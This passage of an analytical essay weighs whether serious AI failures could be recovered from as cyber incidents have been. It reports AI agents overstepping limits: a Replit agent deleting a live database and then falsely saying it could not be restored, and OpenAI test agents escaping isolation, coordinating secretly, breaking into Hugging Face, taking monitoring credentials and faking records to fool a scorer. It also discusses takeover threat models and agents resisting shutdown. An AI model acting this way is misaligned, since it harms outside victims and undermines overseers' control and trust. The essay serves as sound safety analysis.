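People wouldn't necessarily lose a contest with AI that happened only once. Yudkowsky compares superintelligence with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders thought the Germans would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans got through quickly in 1940, and France fell. Commenters on his essay replied that Germany also had only one try at its invasion plan and succeeded. A misaligned AI attempting a takeover might likewise get only one chance.

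This is a fair objection to treating irreversibility as proof that people would fail. But the two sides may not face equal consequences. People don't get another chance after a successful AI takeover, whereas even if an attempt fails and developers switch off the system responsible, they or somebody else could still build another misaligned one.

### Several systems instead of one

People could try to prevent any single AI system from becoming strong enough to overpower everyone else, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible and worth working for. But if companies and governments rely on AI systems to keep each other in check, those systems might be able to overpower everyone else together, even if none could alone. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could have a decisive advantage.

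| Kind of advantage | What would overpower people | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system acting alone | Keeping people and other systems strong enough to resist any one system |
| Coordination | Several systems acting together | Relying less on AI agents for defence, and blocking secret communication between them |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seeking power separately within a short time | Spotting shared triggers, since blocking communication isn't enough |
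| Long-term correlation | Many systems seeking power separately over a longer time | Correcting each system before the next one acts |

AI systems could act at about the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might make a takeover easier for all of them at once. If one system rebelled openly, others might join because they expected it to win or expected people to tighten controls afterwards.

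The risk from multiple AI systems depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If any one of them could take over alone, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a takeover would require at least six, and their faults are independent, the chance that six or more are misaligned is only about 0.015 percent.

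Now suppose that a fifth of each system's risk comes from a mistake that affects all ten, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses. That mistake alone has a 2 percent chance of making all of them misaligned, which raises the total risk more than a hundredfold, to about 2 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why spreading power among many similar systems may protect people much less than it seems.

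Yudkowsky argues that if people rely on several superintelligences to restrain one another, that arrangement also has to work the first time. He doubts that it would, because he expects the systems to be able to negotiate and find that they all do better without people. Adler accepts that any such arrangement has to work on the first try that matters, but he is torn because he feels it should be possible to add some robustness this way.

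Adler's hesitation seems right. An extra safeguard can make an irreversible failure much less likely, even though it can't make the failure reversible. Yudkowsky's answer shows that people would still be taking a critical risk. To show that the risk is high, he also needs to show that many of the systems would be misaligned and able to cooperate.

### Learning from weaker systems

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" soon after it came out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try and thinks powerful AI could disempower people in an abrupt coup. But he thinks people can learn about alignment before that try, and says Yudkowsky often confuses needing to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn beforehand.

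Researchers can build small models that misbehave in the ways they fear, test remedies on them, and study deception in systems that aren't yet good at it. Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers could keep training and correcting systems as their intelligence gradually increased, rather than jumping from a weak system to an overwhelmingly strong one. A system could hardly hide its abilities for years while training rewarded it for impressive work.

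Christiano worries mainly about institutions. He thinks people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without having solved alignment. The cyber record partly supports this, since CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages only after the 2024 outage.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Several commenters on his 2026 essay therefore think the real disagreement is about whether people will learn enough, which is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect they won't. For example, you can't find out whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because an intelligent thief would return the ten and wait for the billion.

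*A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, makes the same point. To test whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator, you might make him the pretend dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still overpower Bob, and he would know it, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had real power, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it would do. Either method relies on a theory of how the AI thinks, and developers would have tested that theory only on weaker systems.

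In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher objects that the example has only one Bob, when there would really be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns and later running a town, then a province. For the disaster to come without warning, each would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks it more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if disaster followed, people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

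Whether developers can catch a misaligned system before it is able to take over depends on whether it misbehaves while it is still weak. Suppose it does something revealing 100 times during that period, and developers have an independent 5 percent chance of catching it each time. The chance that it escapes notice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But if it does nothing revealing until it can take over, developers have no chance to catch it beforehand, however many tests they run.

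There is reason to expect some early takeover attempts. Another participant in the discussion points out that a system might try one with only a 10 percent chance of success if it expected more powerful AIs to replace it soon. Waiting makes sense only if a system expects to be around later or trusts its successors to share its aims. However, fixing every fault that developers can see may leave those they can't. A system that has stopped revealing bad intentions may have lost them or become better at hiding them.

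Christiano and the researcher make a strong case that people will get useful warnings, but they don't show that developers could tell these two possibilities apart. The victims of SolarWinds had the same difficulty after removing every sign of the spies they could find.

### Containing a misaligned system

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that "humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", though he says he omits caveats to put his points in their strongest form. He compares such a system with North Korea, which might have conquered the world with its nuclear weapons two hundred years ago. Today other countries can contain it because they are much stronger. On this view, the danger depends on how powerful a misaligned system is relative to everybody else. Barak accepts that people would be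 doomed if the only superintelligence in the world wanted to destroy them.

He also thinks detection matters more than prevention, much as Lampson does for computer security. If people have stronger systems on their side, they don't need every system to be safe, as long as they notice the unsafe ones in time.

Yudkowsky's side answers that the stronger systems would have to be trustworthy, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. People can judge the governments that contain North Korea from long experience of how governments behave, but they would have no such experience of superintelligent allies. Barak's comparison does show that a single misaligned system needn't be fatal, but only if the systems meant to contain it don't share its faults.

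Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the situation will arise. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Organisations tend to be slowest to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous.

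Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. A system gets that power when people connect it to something important, and they would normally want to see it work reliably on less important tasks first. Developers can also limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Because nobody can predict every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

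This reply is the closest to how people manage computer security, and it has considerable merit. Resilience helps whether a failure comes from a misaligned AI, a criminal or a faulty update. Slow adoption also gives people time to find ordinary faults before they rely on a system for anything important.

Yudkowsky would answer that a patient misaligned system would also do minor tasks reliably. A capable agent might act without permission, too. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not given them access. Slow adoption therefore protects most where a system needs people to connect it to equipment, as in a hospital or a power station, and least where it can break in over the Internet.

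### Losing influence without a single try

People could also lose control without an AI system attempting a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people could no longer recover it.

Their argument starts from the fact that companies currently need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can make demands of both. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. The changes can reinforce each other, because companies that earn money from AI can use that money to influence laws, and those laws may help them replace more people.

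*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible catastrophe in which AI displaces people from jobs until many can't afford what they need to survive. It also describes many smaller disruptions weakening society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. That event might be no worse than earlier ones that people had survived. The decline of manual fallbacks in hospitals and power companies is a modest example of this weakening.

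*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike or refuse to use a product, at least in the early stages. They may also have AI assistants that help them understand what is happening and defend their interests.

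Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could prevent the outcome, but think it would take a great deal of regulation and international coordination. Competition makes that difficult, because a country that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may fall behind one that doesn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that a process can be critical because people are unable or unwilling to stop it.

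Gradual disempowerment supports premise 4 less directly than a sudden takeover does. People would have years to respond, so for most of that time they could still recover from each failure. The danger is that they wouldn't use those years, and that they couldn't tell from any single event when time was running out. Testing one AI system more thoroughly would not solve this, since every system might be doing what its owner wanted.

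### What divides the two sides

The disagreement is partly about how closely weak systems resemble the ones that could overpower people. A participant in the discussion of the book notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions don't always matter. Others reply that training methods often look good until developers push them harder. Developers can collect some evidence by checking whether a safety method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next. A long run of successes would support Christiano, and repeated unexpected failures would support Yudkowsky. But none of those tests would involve a system that could take over, so developers would still have to guess whether the method would work on one.

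The speed of AI progress also matters, but gradual progress wouldn't remove the danger by itself. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes a reviewer's claim that the book's argument depends on AI improving itself explosively. The argument requires only that AI systems go from being unable to overpower people to being able to. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that even gradual improvement could lead to a jump once AI can do research on its own. On that view, a lot depends on whether people could stop development at that stage.

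Much as with worms, the outcome depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people can find and correct a fault. The researcher who described the many Bobs cites a measure by which the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. If developers needed a year to understand and fix a new kind of misbehaviour, AI systems would by then be able to do tasks about four times as long. Christiano himself expects that once AI has a large effect on the world, the world will become unrecognisable in years, or possibly only months, which leaves time for some rounds of correction but not many.

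The two sides also disagree about whether one failure could disable everyone who might respond. NotPetya left most of the world's technicians free to help its victims. If AI agents take over defending networks and supervising other agents, a shared fault could affect both the systems causing the damage and those meant to stop it. Companies could reduce that risk by using models from different developers, unless the developers had made the same mistake.

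## What limited the damage from AI agents so far

AI agents have already deleted live data and broken into companies without anyone telling them to. None of these failures came close to the kind premise 4 describes, but the same questions apply to them as to worms and outages: how far they went, what people could restore, whether anything opposed the repair, and how soon somebody noticed.

### A deleted database

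In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and recovered it.

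The loss was reversible because Replit had a known-good copy that the agent hadn't touched. The only obstacle to repair was the agent's false report, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, a precaution that careful software firms took long before AI agents existed.

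The damage stayed within one customer's project, and the customer saw it himself. Neither was true of the intrusion at Hugging Face a year later.

### How a test became an intrusion

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can attack software. An agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In July OpenAI was running the test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them from reaching the Internet or each other.

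No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages on the internal service that supplied their software packages. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed in these messages. The agents also reached the Internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the same service.

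OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the Internet and from each other, but both barriers depended on one service. This was a common-cause failure, like the loss of Maersk's synchronised servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI accepted their count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

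The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their account is the best independent evidence available, but its more detailed figures are uncertain.

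Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. But of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the other agents. Their decisions were hardly independent, because the agents ran on a couple of related models and were reading the same messages. This was a small-scale example of the secret coordination between AI systems that Joe Carlsmith has warned about.

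### What the agents were after and what they reached

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) and OpenAI's first announcement had both said the agents were stealing answers.

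The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place. They could have passed by submitting their flags.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of source code, and took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

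The harm to customers was small. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) says they extracted three partial datasets. Both could be right, since an agent can open a dataset without copying it.

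The intrusion could have spread much further through Hugging Face's users, who download AI models and software from the company, much as SolarWinds' customers downloaded updates. On 13 July an agent altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it. Nobody merged the change, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages.

### Who noticed, and when

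Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, which uses AI to separate serious alarms from trivial ones. The company cut off the agents on 13 July. They had first extracted secrets from its servers early on Saturday 11 July, about 58 hours before their last recorded action. They gained administrator-level access around midnight that night, so staff had roughly 19 hours to stop them before then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

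When its investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They say the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. Hugging Face knew that the attacker was a group of AI agents, but not which model they ran on or whose they were.

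At first, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after that. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI learned of its agents' role from this reply. OpenAI (2026) announced its role publicly on 21 July, and its August report confirms that date.

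OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Agents left their first message on the package service on 12 May and used the service to reach the Internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the service and knocked it out on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the Internet just after midnight on 8 July.

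Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. That seems fair, since OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the message board. People at the company had seen nearly every part of the problem before the attack, but no one with the authority to stop the test had put the parts together.

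Another developer, Anthropic, took longer to disclose what its agents had done. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own response | Agents extract secrets, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts them off, 13 July | about 2 days |
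| OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face | Agents extract secrets, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's control of its test | Agents reach the Internet through the package service, 26 May | OpenAI blocks agents' access to the service, 20 July | 55 days |
| Anthropic's disclosure | Earliest tests, April | Public announcement, 30 July | at least 3 months |
| SolarWinds | Backdoor reaches customers, March 2020 | FireEye exposes it, December 2020 | more than 8 months |

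The delays don't all measure the same thing, since Anthropic's runs to a public announcement and the victims may have heard earlier. All the AI cases came to light faster than SolarWinds, but the Russian spies worked hard to hide from people, while OpenAI's agents mostly didn't. OpenAI also owned the computers and had records of the agents' reasoning, advantages that SolarWinds' customers lacked. Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did, even though it had neither advantage.

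### Cleaning up

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also called in outside specialists and informed the police. The theft was harder to undo. OpenAI could restrict access to whatever its agents had brought back. But the agents had also stored some stolen material, part of it encrypted, in publicly accessible places, so nobody can rule out that a stranger copied it.

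OpenAI's own clean-up was larger. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The company also began rebuilding the affected servers and databases. By 23 July it had reports that everything running on models from the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still in use and shut that down too.

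As far as the reports show, the agents didn't set out to defeat these repairs, but they made them harder. When OpenAI closed one route to the Internet in early July, agents with impossible tasks looked for another and found it within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. Removing only the agents' accounts would have left them a way back in. The repair was therefore more like evicting the SolarWinds spies than deleting CrowdStrike's faulty file, even though no human opponent was involved.

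The agents could also have interfered with the alarms. On 19 July they obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, less than three hours after it had raised an alarm about them.

Some agents did falsify evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or 7 percent, the agent pretended to run commands while it ran something else. All the fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But the researchers can't rule out having missed better fakes. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' actions, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs or periods. Investigators need trustworthy records to decide what to repair.

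### Why it wasn't worse

The most important limit was probably the agents' narrow aim. Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wiping a company's servers would not have helped the agents find out how a test was scored. They had credentials for production databases and administrator-level access, so they could presumably have done serious damage if their task had seemed to require it. The SolarWinds spies also limited the damage they did, though unlike the agents they knew they were holding back.

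A second limit was that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. They had left programs on Hugging Face's servers, but those programs only carried out commands the agents sent. Nobody has reported that the agents copied their model's weights to computers elsewhere, so they could act only while OpenAI kept them running. OpenAI could have stopped them, but it didn't know it needed to during the three days of the intrusion or for nearly a week afterwards.

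Chance may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because so many agents had stopped and partly because the attack had revealed little about the scoring. The attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face cut the agents off the next day. If the coordinators had kept running, the company might have had to respond to a more persistent attack.

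Cooperation between the two companies mainly helped them understand the attack, since Hugging Face had contained it a week before OpenAI called. By comparing credentials and records, the companies established that they were investigating the same incident, and Hugging Face learned who its attacker was. That depended on a developer willing to admit responsibility. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

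OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In tests after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to 700 attackers would still leave seven. Seven agents could have helped each other far less, but single agents made several of the key discoveries, which the others then copied.

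### What the American government recommends

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document's term for these agents, "super intelligence (SI) agents", includes systems that exist now.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be explicit or implied, and an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Criminals' use of ARTEX doesn't count, because the agents are doing what the criminals want. The agencies define a near miss as an event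 that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when agents got onto the Internet against its rules. That was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company using the definition would have had a reason to investigate then, though it would also need to decide which incidents were serious enough to stop work. The practices ask developers to set such criteria in advance.

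They follow five stages:

| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' access and communication, and train staff to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works and is secure |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public |

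Much of this is ordinary computer security, and the document builds on NIST's existing guidance. Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and paying particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. Guarding those routes helps developers keep the ability to shut agents down, which they would mostly lose if the agents were running on somebody else's computers.

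The only practice listed under recovery concerns when a developer may restart its agents. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why it is needed. The company had fixed the flaws it knew about but hadn't established that the agents were contained, and they escaped again within a day. Containment is difficult to verify because tests can't rule out escape routes that nobody thought to check.

The criticism that the practices leave out victims is overstated, because developers are supposed to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents and share information. But the advice is written for the companies whose agents cause the trouble, and it treats recovery as getting those agents safely back to work. In the cyber cases, recovery meant restoring the victim's systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and find an AI model that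 would help it investigate, all before it heard from the developer responsible. NIST's general guide to incidents covers much of that work, but a victim of somebody else's agents also needs things only the developer has, such as a record of what the agents did and confirmation that they have stopped. A smaller company than Hugging Face might not have managed without that information.

### Evidence of control, or a warning

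These incidents may be evidence that people can manage AI failures much as they manage security failures. Lemkin recovered his data from a copy. Hugging Face caught an intruder of a kind nobody had publicly documented before, removed it, and repaired the damage within days. OpenAI shut down the model responsible, let outsiders examine what had happened, and published the results. The government published advice within three months. This is the cycle of repair and learning that premise 2 requires, and it supports Paul Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will give people useful warnings. Nobody would have learned anything if the agents had hidden their intentions perfectly, as the most pessimistic version of the first-critical-try argument assumes.

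They can also be read as a warning that happened to be mild. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its author. The worm was detected because it overloaded machines, and OpenAI's agents were detected on 4 July because they overloaded the package service. Neither carried a destructive payload. Defenders deserve credit for ending both incidents, but they weren't the main reason the damage was so small.

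Limited ability also made the agents less dangerous. During the period Wijk and colleagues examined, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, they sometimes came into conflict when trying to coordinate, and some crashed their own machines while trying new techniques. More capable agents would make fewer such mistakes. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

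The first reading correctly describes what people did once they understood the problem. But the incident is a poor test of whether people would understand such a problem in time, because the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and paid little attention to people. Even so, OpenAI took 55 days to stop them from misusing one service on its own network. Agents that tried as hard to hide from OpenAI's staff would probably have continued for longer, and they might have used that time to make themselves harder to switch off.

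## Which protections would hold in a serious AI failure

Cyber failures have been survivable for several separate reasons, some of which might not apply to an AI failure. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but a developer can't withdraw an AI model that strangers have copied. Technicians in Ukraine restored power by closing switches by hand, but nobody can end an epidemic that way. The table compares the main protections.

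| Protection | Where it helped in a cyber failure | When it would help with AI | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reach | The Morris worm ran on only two types of computer | People use models with different faults | The models share a fault, or agents adapt to each system |
| Central withdrawal | CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file | The model runs only on its developer's computers | Somebody else has the weights |
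| Known-good copy | Maersk recovered its directory from one offline server | An earlier model lacks the fault | Every version has it, or the harm is outside the computer |
| Repair without an opponent | Deleting one file fixed a crashed computer | The fault is an ordinary mistake | Agents work around each repair |
| Attackers' restraint | The SolarWinds spies read email and wiped nothing | The agents' aim gives them no reason to do more damage | Their aim requires it |
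| Outside help | IBM and Deloitte helped Maersk rebuild | Responders have tools that the failure didn't reach | Responders depend on the same AI |
| Intact equipment | Ukraine's power lines survived the attack | The harm stays inside computers | AI helps somebody kill people or wreck machinery |

### Shared faults and central withdrawal

Most computers on the Internet in 1988 couldn't run the Morris worm, and this variety limited its spread. AI systems are less varied. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A fault in one of those models affects every conversation and agent that depends on it.

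Central supply also makes some faults easy to remove. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and serves customers over the Internet can replace it for everyone at once. After the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, technicians had to repair most of the crashed computers one by one. Governments can use this central control too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models on national security grounds, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that regulators should block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, and compares this with how the FAA treats aircraft.

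Withdrawing a model no longer works once other people have its weights. The developer of GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face investigate its intruders, couldn't recall it, because everyone who downloaded it decides whether to keep using it. A developer that could withdraw a model might still hesitate. If hospitals use the model to read scans and banks use it to check payments, switching it off would cause an outage. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test, even though far less depended on it than on a model used this way.

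### Why an older model may not help

Developers normally keep earlier versions of their models, and reloading one is far less work than Maersk's rebuild. This solves the problem if the fault first appeared in the latest version. But if the fault comes from data or a training method that the developer has used for years, the older versions have it too, just as a backup made after a break-in may contain the intruder's changes. Checking an older version for faults is also harder than checking ordinary data, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and list its aims the way a bank can compare a suspicious balance with its receipts.

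A repair can also introduce a fault. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, reloading a version from before that training would remove the fault but make the model vulnerable to hidden instructions again.

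Loading a different version of a model does not undo what the earlier one did. During one of Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, its model Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. The business would have needed its own backups to restore those records.

### Opposition without human motives

NotPetya's code stayed the same while Maersk rebuilt, so what engineers learned about it on the first day was still true on the tenth. AI agents, however, can respond to a repair, as OpenAI's did in July when they found a new route to the Internet.

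Some systems have resisted more directly. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes a UN panel's finding that in laboratories AI systems "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". Almost any task gives a system some reason to keep running, even without anything like a fear of death, because it can't finish the task once somebody switches it off. Researchers often design such tests to provoke the behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not how common it is.

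The motives that restrain states and criminals may not restrain a misaligned system, which has no territory to retaliate against and may have no use for money. It may also lack the hatred and ambition that lead people to do damage on purpose. How far it went would then depend on what it was trying to do, as was the case with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

A stop order can fail even when nothing resists it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines an officer suspending an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps changing deliveries. The article proposes judging control by whether people can stop such actions in the time available. This standard is sensible because people can apply it without knowing the system's goal.

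### Who would do the repairs

Maersk recovered with engineers and laptops from companies that NotPetya had not hit. As engineers come to rely on AI to write code and investigate attacks, a fault in a popular model could make them less able to help just when victims need them. Hugging Face's investigators faced a milder version of this problem when the leading commercial models refused their requests, but they could switch to another model.

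Governments would also need help, and the companies best able to give it might have caused the failure. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, says that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the policy research organisation RAND ran in 2025 to try out a government response. About 50 people, a third of them current or former officials, played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know who was behind it. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but they wanted its help in locking down networks if AI agents had acted alone, and they could hardly do both. A week later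 in the game, they learned that AI agents were responsible. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

The players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down everything. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan written in advance. RAND's team wrote the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely such an attack is. But the players' trouble working out who was responsible was realistic, since Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it.

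### Harm that no backup reverses

Jeff Alstott, one of five experts in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), said that the resurrection of smallpox keeps him up at night. Lack of knowledge has historically been a barrier to biological weapons, and AI could lower it. Amodei expects AI's biological risks to follow soon after the cyber risks it already poses. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* also reports a fear that AI could help someone gain access to nuclear command systems.

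It is uncertain how much AI adds to what a determined group could already do. But if a biological attack succeeded, the main protections from cyber incidents would help little. A vaccine works somewhat like a patch, since it protects people who aren't yet infected, but factories need months to make enough of it, and it can't reverse deaths.

### A faulty update to a popular model

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model that gives a dangerously wrong answer, such as ten times the correct dose of a medicine, in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of producing one such answer. If customers have a billion conversations a day, they will get about 10,000 of these answers daily.

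If the developer needs five days to recognise the pattern, about 50,000 people will have received a dangerous answer. Releasing the update to 1 percent of customers first would cut that to 500, although the developer would probably take longer to notice because it would see fewer complaints. A wrong answer that sounds right is also harder for a customer to notice than a crashed computer.

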